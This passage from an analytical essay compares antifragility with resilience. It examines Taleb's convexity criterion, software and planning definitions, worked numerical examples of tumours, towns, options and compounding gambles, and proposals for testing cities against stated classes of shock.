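"Dynamic" also has a mathematical sense, meaning only that something changes over time. Sontag (2024), in *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems*, models a tumour whose growth rate depends on the dose of a drug. The number of cells changes, but the rule linking dose to growth rate does not, so his definition concerns gain from variation. Suppose the tumour grows by 4 percent a day without the drug and shrinks by 6 percent a day on a high dose, compounding continuously. Spending equal time on each gives an average rate of −1 percent a day, which leaves about 37 percent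 of the tumour after 100 days. If a steady medium dose shrinks the tumour by 2 percent a day, only about 14 percent is left, so the steady dose is better for the patient. If the medium dose instead lets the tumour grow by 1 percent a day, it reaches 2.7 times its original size, so alternating is much better. Sontag proves a similar result for several interacting cell types, provided each dose lasts long enough.

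A fixed rule can also describe a muscle, if the rule takes the muscle's whole history of loads as an input. The distinction between gaining from variation and growing stronger therefore depends partly on how we describe the system. It still matters in practice because the two properties require different tests. We test for gain from variation by comparing an even schedule of loads with an uneven one, and for strengthening by comparing responses to the same load early and late.

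### Measuring whether a system gets stronger

Software engineers have tried to measure strengthening directly. Grassi, Mirandola and Perez-Palacin (2024), in *A conceptual and architectural characterization of antifragile systems*, begin with a score for how far people can trust a computer system. The score combines how well the system meets its requirements with how sure the engineers are of that judgment. If a discovery, such as an unfamiliar type of attack, lowers the score too far, the engineers release an improved version, which starts a new phase. A system is antifragile if its score at the start of each phase is at least as high as at the start of the previous one. The requirements must stay the same throughout so that the scores are comparable.

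A system can meet this definition without growing stronger. "At least as high" admits a system whose score never changes, and the score can also rise just because the engineers have learned more about the system. In their example of a computer network exposed to malware, a network that appears to meet both its requirements, judged with a confidence of 0.6, scores 0.6. A network that meets only the more important requirement, judged with a confidence of 0.95, scores 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 and ranks higher.

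Participants in a 2024 computer science seminar at Dagstuhl preferred a simpler definition of antifragility, as a system's ability to improve its own resilience over time (Burton, Calinescu and Mirandola, 2024, *Resilience and Antifragility of Autonomous Systems*). One working group compared antifragility to the first derivative of resilience, or its rate of change. Resilience can be low and still increase, so by this measure an antifragile system need not be resilient. For example, a hospital robot would qualify if it failed badly after every disturbance, but a little less badly each time. Another group held that the improvement need not be steady, whereas Grassi and colleagues allow no setbacks between phases.

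Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) turned the idea into software in *RESMETRIC*. The program finds the dips in a record of a system's performance over time. For each dip, it can measure the lowest point, the speed of recovery or the level the system recovers to. One formula on the software's PyPI page, *ResMetric*, gives the share of lost performance that the system regains. If performance falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and returns to 0.8, the system has regained 0.3 of the 0.4 it lost, or 75 percent.

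The program then scores how the chosen measure changes from dip to dip. A measure that falls every time scores 0, one that both rises and falls scores between 0 and 1, and one that rises every time scores 1 plus its average rate of improvement. The invented figures below show the share regained after each of four shocks, spaced one unit of time apart.

| Share of lost performance regained | Antifragility score |
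|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 0.60, 0.80, 0.70, 0.90 | Between 0 and 1 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0 |

The system in the second row scores as high as the one in the first row, even though it never regains more than half of what it lost. Most people would rather depend on the system in the last row, which regains nearly everything each time but scores zero.

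Koenig and colleagues got a similar result when they tried the program on four machine-learning systems that identify gases in a pipeline while the sensors deteriorate. The program gave the highest antifragility score to the worst performer, a baseline system trained offline whose accuracy stayed below 80 percent throughout, and the lowest to a system designed to keep learning. When they switched to another method of detecting dips, the baseline's score almost doubled and the scores of two other systems fell to zero. The program could not score the system that kept learning, because it now had only one dip. Koenig and colleagues concluded that a naive measure of this kind may not capture what people mean by antifragility.

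The program also has no data on the size of the shocks. If each shock is milder than the last, a system that has not adapted can appear to be getting stronger.

### What would count as evidence

Showing a gain from variation requires comparing even and uneven schedules, as in the mouse experiments on cancer drugs, using the same system or matched copies of it. If the system changes during the test, the comparison can't separate the two properties. For example, alternating hard and easy training days might beat steady training because of the shape of the response curve, or because the hard days changed the muscle.

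Strengthening requires a retest. *Beyond Resilience* expresses this as

G = U(Φ(θ, s), s) − U(θ, s).

Here θ is the original system, s is a shock, Φ(θ, s) is the system after it has adapted, and U is how well a system performs under the shock. In the paper's invented example, performance is 1 − 0.3s² before adaptation and 1 + 0.2s² afterwards. Adaptation raises performance under a shock of 0.5 from 0.925 to 1.05, so G is 0.125. The retest should use a different shock of the same type as the one that prompted the change, because engineers can easily fix a system against a single past event. Comparing the system before and after is hard because there is usually only one physical system, and the original no longer exists once it has adapted. The paper suggests using a detailed computer model, a change that engineers can reverse, or a separate system as a control.

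The same paper reports a trend that looks like improvement but may not be. On a test rig for industrial control equipment, the disturbance to the process tended to shrink over 14 successive attacks (a rank correlation of −0.69, p = 0.007). But the data did not identify the types of attack, so the later ones may have been less disruptive. Nobody had recorded an adaptation and then retested the equipment, either. The paper therefore does not count the trend as proof of improvement.

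Being better off after a shock is a third property. Suppose a town burns down and its people replace it with larger timber houses, built closer together. The town may be richer than before, but the next fire of the same size will do more damage. A prosperous decade after one fire does not show that a town has grown stronger or that it benefits from variation. To show that it has grown stronger, researchers would have to compare the damage from two similar fires and check that towns that had never burned were not becoming safer just as quickly. To show a benefit from variation, they would have to compare towns with the same average exposure to fire, spread evenly in some and unevenly in others.

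## What separates antifragility from resilience

Many planners would call the burned timber town resilient, because it recovered and then did better than before. Others would call only the recovery resilience. Curci and Chiffi therefore distinguish two senses of the word. In the restricted sense, a resilient system restores the functions and output it had before the shock ("bouncing back"). In the extended sense, it may also produce better results than before ("bouncing forward").

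Blečić and Cecchini make a similar division. They define strict resilience as a return to the earlier equilibrium or to something that works equally well. The broader kind, which they often find in the planning literature, also includes adapting, innovating and transforming. From here on, *strict resilience* refers to the first kind and *extended resilience* to the second.

Antifragility differs from strict resilience by definition. It is much harder to distinguish from extended resilience, and writers have proposed several ways to do so.

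### Gain rather than recovery

Taleb gave the simplest criterion in his Edge answer, where he called antifragile whatever benefits from variability "on average". This includes the option but excludes the brick, the Phoenix and a bridge rebuilt to the same design after a flood. It doesn't exclude extended resilience, because a system that ends up better than before has also gained. It also leaves open whether the system must gain from variation, grow stronger or merely be better off afterwards.

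Blečić and Cecchini's test is looser. A thing passes if even some disturbances can help it, and almost anything meets that standard. A stopped clock counts as antifragile because a knock occasionally starts it, even though most knocks would damage it. Similarly, it is hard to think of a city that no unexpected event could ever help. If nearly every city is antifragile, the label can't help a planner choose between two policies.

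Taleb's definition excludes the clock because it requires a gain on average. Suppose one knock in fifty starts the clock, a gain of 100 dollars, and each of the other forty-nine does 10 dollars of damage. The average knock then costs 7.80 dollars. But this calculation requires knowing how often each kind of knock occurs, and nobody knows that for the shocks that may hit a city. Blečić and Cecchini want planners to stop relying on such forecasts and to examine how a city could respond to whatever happens. Their loose wording suits that aim, but it does little to distinguish what is antifragile from what isn't.

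*Beyond Resilience* defines antifragility much more narrowly. It places systems in five states (fragile, reliable, robust, resilient and antifragile) and warns against using "antifragile" to mean "very resilient". To count as antifragile, a system must turn a disturbance into a lasting reduction in its future susceptibility, or into a wider range of conditions to which it can safely adapt. A company that restores its files from backups after a cyberattack is resilient. If it also redesigns its network so that later attacks of that type reach fewer machines, and the redesign lasts, it would qualify as antifragile.

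The strictest form of the gain criterion requires the system to grow stronger, which separates antifragility from merely being better off. But it excludes options, the example that gave Taleb the idea, because an option never grows stronger.

### Optionality and the limit case

For Blečić and Cecchini, the core difference is *optionality*, which means having choices without obligations. A system with optionality can take up unexpected opportunities and limit the harm from unexpected threats. They argue that strict resilience lacks what they call optionality in the strong sense.

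A public transport system can have optionality in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, it gives passengers options by letting them reach more of the city. Resilience is enough to protect those options, and a planner may reasonably want the system running again soon after a storm. In the strong sense, the system itself would have to improve because of something unforeseen. For example, a bus company might keep a storm detour after finding that it attracts more passengers than the old route.

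Optionality helps to explain how a firm or an investor can gain from surprises. But if antifragility required options, the body wouldn't qualify, because a muscle has no control over whether it responds to a load and no way to avoid one that will tear it. And options produce a gain only if at least one of them leads to something better than the starting point. A hospital with a backup generator can switch to it when the grid fails, but that only maintains its power supply.

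In their 2020 matrix, Blečić and Cecchini also treated strict resilience as the *limit case* of antifragility, at the end of the scale where gains are zero or small. They later put the gain at zero in *Urban policy design for antifragility*, which makes the boundary clearer. A scale is hard to reconcile with their claim that optionality is a watershed, because a limit case differs only in degree. They could resolve this by treating optionality as a matter of degree too, with more or better options allowing larger gains.

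In their 2020 article, Blečić and Cecchini treat strict resilience as a limit case of antifragility. Curci and Chiffi reverse this when they write that Blečić and Cecchini interpret antifragility as a limit case of extended resilience. The article proposes renaming extended resilience "antifragility", so it could hardly treat one as a limit case of the other. Blečić and Cecchini keep the original direction in a later chapter, which appears in the book that Curci and Chiffi edited, as does Curci and Chiffi's own chapter.

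It matters which concept is more general, because if antifragility were an extreme form of resilience, resilience researchers could fairly say they had already covered it. In the original version, resilience is antifragility with the gain reduced to zero, so Blečić and Cecchini recommend antifragility as the more general goal for governing cities.

With the report corrected, the two pairs still disagree. Blečić and Cecchini think extended resilience and antifragility are largely the same thing under two names, while Curci and Chiffi think even extended resilience lacks something.

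### New functions

Curci and Chiffi distinguish antifragility from resilience by the emergence of new functions, an idea they credit to the risk researcher Terje Aven. Aven's *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications* (2015) analyses Taleb's concept in detail for risk specialists. As Curci and Chiffi present his argument, resilience concerns whether a system can sustain its established functions under stress, while antifragility concerns what the system may become later, when it may gain functions it did not have before.

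Curci and Chiffi conclude that extended resilience does not fundamentally change a system's structure and functions, no matter how much its results improve. An antifragile system gains partly through new functions, which may come from redundant parts of its structure.

*Antifragile Organizations* (Munoz, Papakosmas and colleagues, 2025) describes how, during the COVID-19 pandemic, breweries, distilleries and perfume makers produced hand sanitiser when it ran short, and teams of engineers redesigned assembly operations to produce ventilators. It calls such abilities latent, since nobody may notice them until a crisis makes them useful.

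But a muscle that grows under load gains no new function; it does what it did before with more force. By Curci and Chiffi's criterion, this is extended resilience, although muscle growth is one of Taleb's standard examples of antifragility. Curci and Chiffi say they are not interpreting Taleb, so this is not inconsistent, but they are defining a narrower property under the same name.

How many functions a system has also depends partly on how we describe them. A distillery that starts making sanitiser has gained a function if its original function was to make drinks, but has only found new customers if its function was to distil alcohol. An immune system that learns to recognise a new virus has gained a function if we describe its work as fighting that virus, or improved an old one if we describe its work as fighting infection. Curci and Chiffi do not provide a rule for choosing between such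 descriptions.

The criterion also conflicts with one from software engineering. Grassi, Mirandola and Perez-Palacin score a computer system against fixed requirements. A program that acquired a new purpose after a shock would clearly meet Curci and Chiffi's criterion, but Grassi and colleagues could not score it.

### Seeking exposure

Curci and Chiffi also distinguish antifragility from resilience by how managers treat uncertainty, a criterion they take from the management researchers Munoz, Billsberry and Ambrosini (2022). Managers of a resilient system, even one resilient in the extended sense, should minimise its future exposure to uncertainty, while managers of an antifragile system would try to increase that exposure. Munoz and colleagues call deliberate exposure a fundamental precursor of gaining from uncertain conditions.

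This criterion is useful because it lets us ask whether anyone responsible for the system has reason to want another shock. The holder of an option has reason to want another large price swing. The people who run the timber town have no reason to want another fire, even if the town prospered after the last one. That is good evidence that its prosperity came from something other than the fire, such as insurance money or a growing regional economy.

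Seeking exposure does not prove that a system gains from it, however. A trader who sells insurance against market crashes has sought exposure, and a crash may ruin him. A system can also gain without seeking exposure, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, one of Taleb's own examples. A system's owner has reason to seek more variation within a range where the system gains from it, but someone has to establish that gain first.

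The company cases in *Antifragile Organizations* can't establish antifragility. Munoz and colleagues chose Disney, Zoom and Tractor Supply because the pandemic had threatened them and they had ultimately thrived, so the sample leaves out firms that took similar risks and failed.

Disney had been buying into streaming since 2016 and launched Disney+ in November 2019, a few months before the pandemic closed its parks. The service had 164 million subscribers by late 2022, but Disney also announced 28,000 layoffs in its parks, cruise and retail businesses in 2020. It had taken a commercial risk on streaming but had not sought exposure to a pandemic. Disney was both prepared and lucky in its timing, and three success stories aren't enough to show how much each mattered.

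### Whole systems and repeated shocks

Curci and Chiffi add that a single component can be resilient, whereas only a whole system can be antifragile. This would stop a mayor from calling a city antifragile because one district prospered after a flood. But Taleb calls both muscles and options antifragile, and a muscle is part of a body, while an option is usually part of someone's wealth. What counts as the whole also depends on who is describing it, since a port is both part of a city and a complicated system itself. Stating the level at which the gain was measured, such as the district or the city, prevents the same mistake and still allows parts such as muscles to be called antifragile.

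They also hold that the difference between resilience and antifragility becomes clear only when disturbances recur. The two are easier to confuse after a single shock, because a town that has rebuilt to a higher standard could be either resilient or antifragile. Curci and Chiffi expect that over a series of shocks an antifragile system will keep gaining by developing new functions, while a resilient one will be unable to. Koenig and colleagues also need a series, because their software scores the trend in a system's recovery from one disruption to the next.

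This is sound advice for testing whether something strengthens, but it is less useful as a definition. An option gains from variation because of the terms of its contract, which can be read without watching several price swings. The test is hard to apply to a city in practice, because great fires or earthquakes may come a century apart, and by the second one the city will have changed for many reasons unconnected with the first.

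### Whether antifragility is always good

Cañizares and colleagues also see a difference in value. Robustness is only as good as what it preserves, and a robust pattern of poverty is bad. Resilience researchers have said the same of resilience, since poverty traps can be resilient. Cañizares and colleagues consider antifragility desirable in itself, because we can't help wanting things that can get better.

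Whether antifragility is good depends on what is getting better, and at what. Bacterial resistance, for example, helps the bacteria but harms the patient. Blečić and Cecchini point out that many bad things are antifragile, such as stubborn addictions and the adaptation of viruses, parasites and predators.

Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, make a different argument against the value of antifragility. They argue that a beggar has nothing to lose and can only benefit from change if he survives it, so on Taleb's reasoning begging is one of the most desirable conditions. They add that a person who is rich, young, healthy and loved is in the most fragile condition of all, yet would never agree to swap. The argument overstates the beggar's safety, since he can lose his health. But Kovalenko and Sornette are right that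 we can't judge how well off a system is by whether shocks help or harm it. A planner who pursued antifragility alone could choose a poor city with little to lose over a rich one.

### The case that the word is redundant

The most serious objection to all these criteria is that resilience researchers described the same thing before Taleb named it. In 1978 Holling, the ecologist who had redefined resilience five years earlier, called it an ability to "absorb and utilize (or even benefit from) change". Writing about environmental management, he suggested, for instance, that foresters could let insect pests thin a forest where it was not economical for people to do it.

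Cañizares and colleagues, who drew attention to the passage, conclude that Holling's resilience is closer to antifragility than to robustness. The only difference they identify is that Holling's resilience includes both the capacity of ecosystems to change and improve and the ability of societies to look after and use that capacity.

Planners also extended the meaning of "resilience". The planning scholar Simin Davoudi and her colleagues describe an "evolutionary resilience" with four parts: persistence, preparedness (a capacity to learn), adaptability and transformability (being innovative). Blečić and Cecchini accept that the last three are features of antifragility, which leaves only persistence as resilience in the strict sense. Cañizares and colleagues write that the 100 Resilient Cities programme used resilience as an idea for transforming cities, their infrastructure and their governance.

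Infrastructure engineers have done much the same. Mentges and colleagues report that some define adaptive capacity, one component of resilience, as the ability to learn from past disruptions and so improve the other components. Resilience then grows from one shock to the next, which is very close to what software engineers call antifragility. Mentges and colleagues also discuss the safety researcher David Woods, who treats resilience as the opposite of brittleness. A brittle system collapses suddenly at or beyond the edge of its operating range, whereas a resilient one extends gracefully when something unexpected happens.

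Kovalenko and Sornette give the fullest version of the objection. They describe four levels of resilience. The first two are Holling's engineering and ecological resilience. The third is viability, which means keeping within the conditions a system needs to function or survive, possibly with continuous outside management. At the fourth level, the system adapts its own components and may even turn into a completely different structure.

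Kovalenko and Sornette also summarise a system's response to a shock in four numbers, written (λ, τ₁, Λ, τ₂). Performance falls from W₀, its level just before the shock, to a low of λW₀ over time τ₁, then reaches ΛW₀ after a further time τ₂. If a region's output falls from 100 to 60 in one month, then climbs to 110 over two years, its response is (0.6, one month, 1.1, two years). They note that Λ may exceed 1, so this measure of resilience already covers systems that end up better than before.

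They also explain the apparent benefits of stress. Muscles, bones and the immune system evolved to deal with loads and germs that were always present. They consider it "almost a tautology" that such a system deteriorates without stress, because stress is one of its normal inputs. On this account, the older idea of adaptive systems covers what is true in antifragility.

The evolutionary explanation is plausible for bodies, but explaining why muscles respond to load doesn't make the response any less real. A trainer still has to know how much load helps, how much harms, and whether uneven loads work better than even ones. Cities don't have the same kind of evolutionary history, so if they do gain from some shocks, that would need another explanation.

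Kovalenko and Sornette also object that a supposedly antifragile system gains only from particular stressors and remains vulnerable to others, and they conclude that antifragility does not exist as such. Their premise is correct, and Taleb accepts it, but their conclusion goes too far. A system can be antifragile to some stressors without being antifragile to all of them, just as a coat can be waterproof without being bulletproof. The objection does apply to anyone who calls a whole city antifragile without naming a stressor.

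### The reply

Blečić and Cecchini answer that a word covering both recovery and transformation means very little. They quote a warning by Davoudi and Libby Porter that resilience might become "an empty signifier" that can be used to justify almost any end. They also argue that writers would not have to keep adding adjectives such as "adaptive", "transformative" and "evolutionary" if "resilient" already carried those meanings.

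Their complaint matters in practice because residents who vote for a council's promise of a "resilient" response to flooding cannot know what they will get. In the strict sense of the word, the council should rebuild the flooded houses as they were, but in the extended sense it might move the residents uphill and turn the land into a park.

Kovalenko and Sornette's essay has the same problem. Their fourth level of resilience includes turning into a completely different structure, but a few paragraphs later they define resilience as the amount of stress a system can bear "without a considerable transformation". *Resilience* likewise defines the term first as recovery from shocks, then more broadly, for change in general, as a combination of robustness and adaptivity.

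Writers have drawn opposite conclusions about resilience from one article. Curci and Chiffi cite the ecologist Brian Walker and colleagues (2004) for the view that a resilient system reorganises to retain its function, structure and identity. Kovalenko and Sornette cite the same article when they argue that systems can adapt and transform fundamentally, and that the concept of resilience needs a level that covers such changes.

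Many resilience researchers also want a narrower term. The Resilience Alliance, the most influential research network in the field, recently returned to a definition based on maintaining essentially the same functions, which excludes transformation. It was responding to the ecologists Brand and Jax, who had argued that loose use was making the term vague and unfit for science. Cañizares and colleagues think this definition misreads Holling, but it shows that researchers could limit "resilience" to recovery and keep "transformation" as a separate term, without needing a new word.

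So the reply shows that the two ideas need separate names, but not that "antifragility" is a good name for the second. Blečić and Cecchini offer it as an umbrella term for parts of strategic planning, adaptive planning, evolutionary resilience and other existing approaches, which gives it too many meanings, the same problem "resilience" has. Antifragility already covers both gaining from variation and growing stronger. If it also has to cover transformation and innovation, it could become as empty a term as "resilience".

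Taleb's mathematics is harder to call redundant. "Extended resilience" covers most of what people mean when they say that a city came back stronger, but none of the wider definitions of resilience above includes his claim about convexity, that with the same average stress, a more variable schedule gives a better average outcome. Holling's example of African grasslands comes close, because intense bursts of grazing preserved them better than steady grazing did. But he used it to explain how variation helps a system persist, and did not propose a general rule about averages.

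### Four cases

The criteria give different results even for simple cases, such as a bridge that engineers rebuild to its old design after a flood, a person vaccinated against measles, a distillery that switches from gin to hand sanitiser in a pandemic and earns more than before, and an option to buy oil at 10 dollars. For the vaccinated person, the stressor is the vaccine and the outcome is how much harm a later infection does. For the option, the shock is a large change in the price of oil.

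The bridge fails every criterion that anyone can apply after one flood, so by those criteria it is at most resilient. The vaccinated person and the option are among the best examples of antifragility, but each fails at least one criterion. Whether the distillery meets the criteria depends on facts that one crisis can't reveal.

| Criterion | Rebuilt bridge | Vaccinated person | Distillery | Option |
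|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain rather than recovery | No | Yes, against measles | Yes, in profit | Yes, on average, as prices vary more |
| Lasting fall in susceptibility | No | Yes, while immunity lasts | Only if it keeps the ability to switch | No, the terms never change |
| Optionality | No | Yes in choosing the vaccine, no in the immune response | Yes, if it can go back to gin | Yes, by contract |
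| New functions | No | Depends whether immunity to measles counts as new | Yes if its function is making drinks, no if it is distilling alcohol | No |
| Reason to seek more exposure | No | To the vaccine, not to measles | Unclear, since the next crisis may not need alcohol | Yes, to wider price swings |
| Gain by the whole system | No | Yes, for one disease | Yes for the firm, though perhaps not for every employee | Yes for the contract, not necessarily for the holder's total wealth |
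| Gain over repeated shocks | Unknown until the next flood, but unlikely with the same design | Yes, a later exposure can test it | Unknown until the next crisis | Follows from the contract while it lasts |

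## What a financial option has that a city may lack

An option gains from variation because of its contract, but a distillery has no such contract, let alone a city. Antifragility applies to bodies, cities and states only to the extent that they share an option's useful features.

Four features of a financial option matter most. The buyer can lose no more than the fee. The contract fixes the payoff for every price of the underlying asset. Everyone involved measures the gain in money. A buyer who loses can usually try again, because each fee is a small part of her wealth.

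| Condition | Option | Engineered component | City | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped loss | Yes, at the fee | Often, at the cost of a replacement, unless the failure spreads | In part, through insurance and outside aid | Rarely, since few outsiders could absorb the loss |
| Known payoff rule | Yes, by contract | Largely, from tests on copies | Only estimates, and the city keeps changing | Only estimates, and people can change the rules themselves |
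| One agreed scale of gain | Yes, money | Usually, the specification | No | No |
| Chance to repeat the bet | Yes | Yes, with copies | Only for small trials | Hardly ever |

### A capped loss

The buyer of an option can lose no more than the fee, because the seller has agreed to bear any further loss. When some components fail, the loss is similarly limited. If a power surge destroys a fuse and nothing else burns, the owner loses only the fuse.

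Insurers and national governments may cover part of a city's losses, but no contract caps the total. Swanstrom (2008) reported in *Regional Resilience* that New Orleans still had only about 72 percent of the population it had before Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

An investor can also limit a loss by walking away. Management researchers call an investment that opens up later choices, such as a pilot plant, a "real option". Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argued that an investment made in stages is an option only if the investor is willing and able to abandon it.

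It is easy to decide when to give up on a financial option, because it expires on a set date and the market shows its value whatever the holder does. A struggling project often has no expiry date, and its value depends partly on what its managers do next. One success proves that a technology can work, but no number of failures rules it out, because more time or a different market might rescue it. A project's managers and the executives who review it also tend to disagree about when to stop.

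A council that opens a trial tram line would face the same difficulty. If few people ride it, supporters can ask for another year or a longer route, and meanwhile other people will have bought flats near the stops. A strict rule for closing the line would limit the loss, but Adner and Levinthal point out that strict rules also make firms waste discoveries from projects that fail at their original purpose. This is a problem for antifragile planning because unplanned discoveries are much of what optionality is supposed to provide, and a city can use fewer of them if it limits its losses more tightly.

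### A known payoff rule

A manufacturer can test a hundred copies of a component until they break. Nobody will do that to a city, and large shocks are too rare for researchers to learn from one city's records how it responds to them.

Statistical methods for extremes can estimate how often large shocks occur, but they don't estimate the curvature of a city's response. To address this, the engineer Ali Ghoroghi's *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* proposes combining simulated stress tests with data from several cities, after adjusting for differences such as capacity, road layout and institutions.

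Without those adjustments, the pooled data can show a curve that no city has. Suppose three towns have floods of 10, 20 and 30 centimetres respectively. The first two lose 1 million dollars per centimetre, and the third, which has better drains, loses half a million. Their losses are 10, 20 and 15 million dollars. Plotted together, the points suggest that harm levels off as floods get deeper, which would make the response convex, even though each town's response is a straight line.

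A model of the city can make up for the shortage of data, but only if it includes the right variables. Taleb and Douady acknowledge that their test can't detect an important variable that is missing from the model. For example, a flood model that omits an electricity substation in a basement will give a smooth curve up to the depth at which the power fails.

In social systems, people also change the payoff curve because, as Blečić and Cecchini point out, they build their expectations of the future into their present plans. An option to buy oil at 10 dollars, by contrast, pays the same at a price of 15 whether or not anyone expected the rise.

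The flooded shop described earlier shows how much this can matter. It loses 16,000 dollars a year from steady floods but an average of only 12,000 from varying ones. Suppose a council sees those figures, lets the floods vary and promises to compensate shopkeepers in full. If the owner then keeps twice as much stock, every flood does twice the damage, and the average loss rises to 24,000 dollars. The response is still convex, but the policy has raised losses by half instead of cutting them by the quarter expected from the old curve.

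Expectations can also help, as when residents who expect floods move their boilers upstairs. Either way, a policy may change the curve that planners measured before it. Official scores can similarly become unreliable once they are put to use. Ghoroghi cites Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good one when people use it for control. If a government paid districts for scoring well on antifragility, some would find it easier to change how they recorded their losses than to cope with them better.

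### One agreed scale of gain

A component has a specification, so engineers usually know what counts as doing better. Blečić and Cecchini argue that optimising part of a city is uncontroversial only if people agree on its purpose, a single criterion measures its performance, and the results are predictable. They doubt that a whole city can meet these conditions, because its residents use it to pursue different ends. Members of a society also disagree about how much output, liberty or equality should count.

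Whether variation does harm can depend on the unit of measurement, even when everyone cares about the same thing. Suppose traffic on a ten-kilometre road moves at 40 kilometres an hour every day, so that each trip takes 15 minutes. If it instead moves at 20 one day and 60 the next, the average of the two speeds is still 40, but the trips take 30 minutes and 10 minutes, an average of 20. Variation has made the road worse when measured by trip time, but not when measured by average speed. Any claim about curvature therefore needs a stated unit as well as a stated outcome.

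### One history

An average gain is a good guide for someone who can place many small bets, but it can be misleading for something that has only one history and carries its losses forward.

*The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) illustrates this with a coin toss that raises a person's wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails. The average result of a toss is a 5 percent gain. But one head and one tail, in either order, leave the person with 90 percent of the starting wealth (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9).

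Suppose a city's tax base follows this rule and starts at 100 million dollars. After two periods, four equally likely paths end at 225, 90, 90 and 36 million. The average is 110.25 million, the same as steady growth of 5 percent a period would give, yet three of the four paths end below the start. After twenty periods the average is about 265 million, but a city with ten good periods and ten bad ones has about 35 million. Only about a quarter of the possible paths end above 100 million.

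A few very lucky paths make the average high, but a city gets only one path. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) shows that as the number of rounds of the same coin toss grows, it becomes almost certain that a given gambler's wealth will shrink by about 5 percent a round.

This exposes a gap in the test for curvature. If the tax base stays at 100 without variation, and rises to 150 or falls to 60 with it, the average with variation is 105. The test gives +5, so the response looks convex. But growth that compounds depends on the logarithm of the outcome, and the same test on logarithms gives

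[ln(1.5) + ln(0.6)]/2 − ln(1) ≈ −0.053.

Variation raises the average tax base but lowers its long-run growth rate. A cap on losses does not prevent this, since growth falls here even though no period's loss exceeds 40 percent. For anything that compounds, the test should use the long-run growth rate.

Some gains and losses don't compound. If the city gained 50 million or lost 40 million each period regardless of its size, it would gain about 100 million over a typical twenty periods. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) makes the general point that fluctuations around the same average reduce long-run growth when results multiply, but not when they add. Repairs that a city pays for out of its yearly budget are mostly additive, but losing residents and firms is closer to multiplicative because those who leave would have attracted others.

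An option buyer avoids this trap by choosing a small stake. Someone who bets only a quarter of her wealth on each toss multiplies her wealth by 1.125 if she wins and by 0.9 if she loses. One win and one loss leave her with 1.0125 times what she started with, so her wealth grows slowly. A city can't expose only a quarter of itself to an earthquake, but it can try a new parking rule in one district. The fourth condition therefore holds better for policies a city chooses than for disasters.

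Sharing gains and losses also helps. Peters notes that an average of this kind describes what happens when many parties pool their results. If two cities with independent luck pooled their tax bases and divided them equally after every period, they would shrink by only about 0.2 percent a period. Three cities doing the same would grow by about 1.6 percent a period. A country could therefore gain from risks that would shrink each of its cities separately, provided it shares the proceeds and the same shock does not hit all the cities at once.

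Peters goes much further, arguing that economics has rested on a mistake about averages for centuries. Economists reject this claim, for example in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020). The arithmetic of the coin toss doesn't depend on who is right. In Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 theory, an ancestor of the economics Peters attacks, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's wealth, so someone following that theory would also decline the bet.

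People seem to recognise the difference, at least in a laboratory. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019), a Copenhagen group gave participants about 150 dollars and had them choose between gambles, 312 times with fixed sums at stake and 312 times with fixed proportions of their wealth. Participants were more cautious when the results compounded, close to the level that maximises long-run growth. For the same reason, residents whose savings are tied up in one house might refuse a policy that raises the city's average.

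### The case for transfer

Taleb and Douady make the strongest claim for applying the idea outside finance. They call their measure universal and apply it to "any object that has a probability distribution", whether or not anyone knows the distribution. Economists had tied risk to people's preferences, which an object like a coffee cup doesn't have. Taleb and Douady's measure depends only on how outcomes respond to stress, so it can cover cups, bridges and public budgets. Their examples include the risk of famine in a population that depends on one crop.

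The test is also practical because it needs no forecast of rare events. For an airport, Taleb and Douady suggest working out the average travel time with 10 percent more traffic and with 10 percent less. If the extra traffic lengthens travel time much more than the reduction shortens it, the airport is running too close to its limit.

This is a good argument for testing airports. Travel time is a reasonable measure of what passengers want, engineers can simulate the queues, and traffic varies every day. Many other parts of a city, such as drains, hospitals and power lines, are similar enough for the test to be useful.

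The argument for testing whole cities for antifragility is weaker. The measure applies to a single quantity with a probability distribution, and a city has thousands of these. Its rents, deaths and tax revenue may respond to the same shock in opposite ways, and the measure will produce a separate result for each.

Warnings of fragility are also safer to act on than findings of antifragility. If harm accelerates as traffic rises by 10 and then 20 percent, the airport has reason to add capacity, and if the warning is wrong, it will have some unused space. Evidence that a city seems to gain from small and medium floods does not show that it would gain from a large one, and people could die if the city relied on that evidence.

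### A framework, with little practice so far

Blečić and Cecchini want planners to adopt antifragility, but they claim less for it than Taleb and Douady do. They apply to it Swanstrom's remark that resilience is "more than a metaphor but less than a theory" and at best a conceptual framework. A framework suggests what to look for, such as whether a plan can be reversed or whether one failure would spread. It does not make testable predictions about which cities gain from which shocks, as a theory would.

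Aven's assessment of antifragility in risk analysis is also favourable but limited. He considers the concept an important addition to current practice because it draws attention to how risk and performance change over time, and to the need for some variation and risk now to achieve high performance later. This gives analysts a reason to ask about the benefits of variation, but it isn't evidence that a particular organisation or city has benefited from it.

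In *Beyond Resilience: Towards Antifragility?* (2023), an opinion piece separate from the cybersecurity paper with a similar title, the risk consultant David Hillson found that people had made little progress in putting antifragility to practical use in more than ten years. He still thinks it could be powerful, and uses three metaphors to outline four types that organisations might develop. One is "rheopectic" antifragility, named after fluids that thicken under sustained stress. The metaphors may suggest things to try, but the behaviour of these fluids is not evidence that a company would grow stronger under stress.

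Three years later, *On David Hillson's Paper* (Walenta, 2026) still listed empirical studies of long-lived organisations as future work. Slow progress doesn't refute the idea, since organisations may be using the same methods under older names. But there is little evidence that antifragility works as a management method.

### Claiming antifragility only within a range

Ghoroghi proposes a way to make the claim testable. Let S be the size of a shock from a stated class, such as surges in travel demand or road closures, and let Φ be the city's performance. The response curve is

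g(s) = the average of Φ when S = s.

The city is antifragile to that class of shock if g is convex over a stated range of shock sizes. Outside that range, it may be resilient, robust or fragile.

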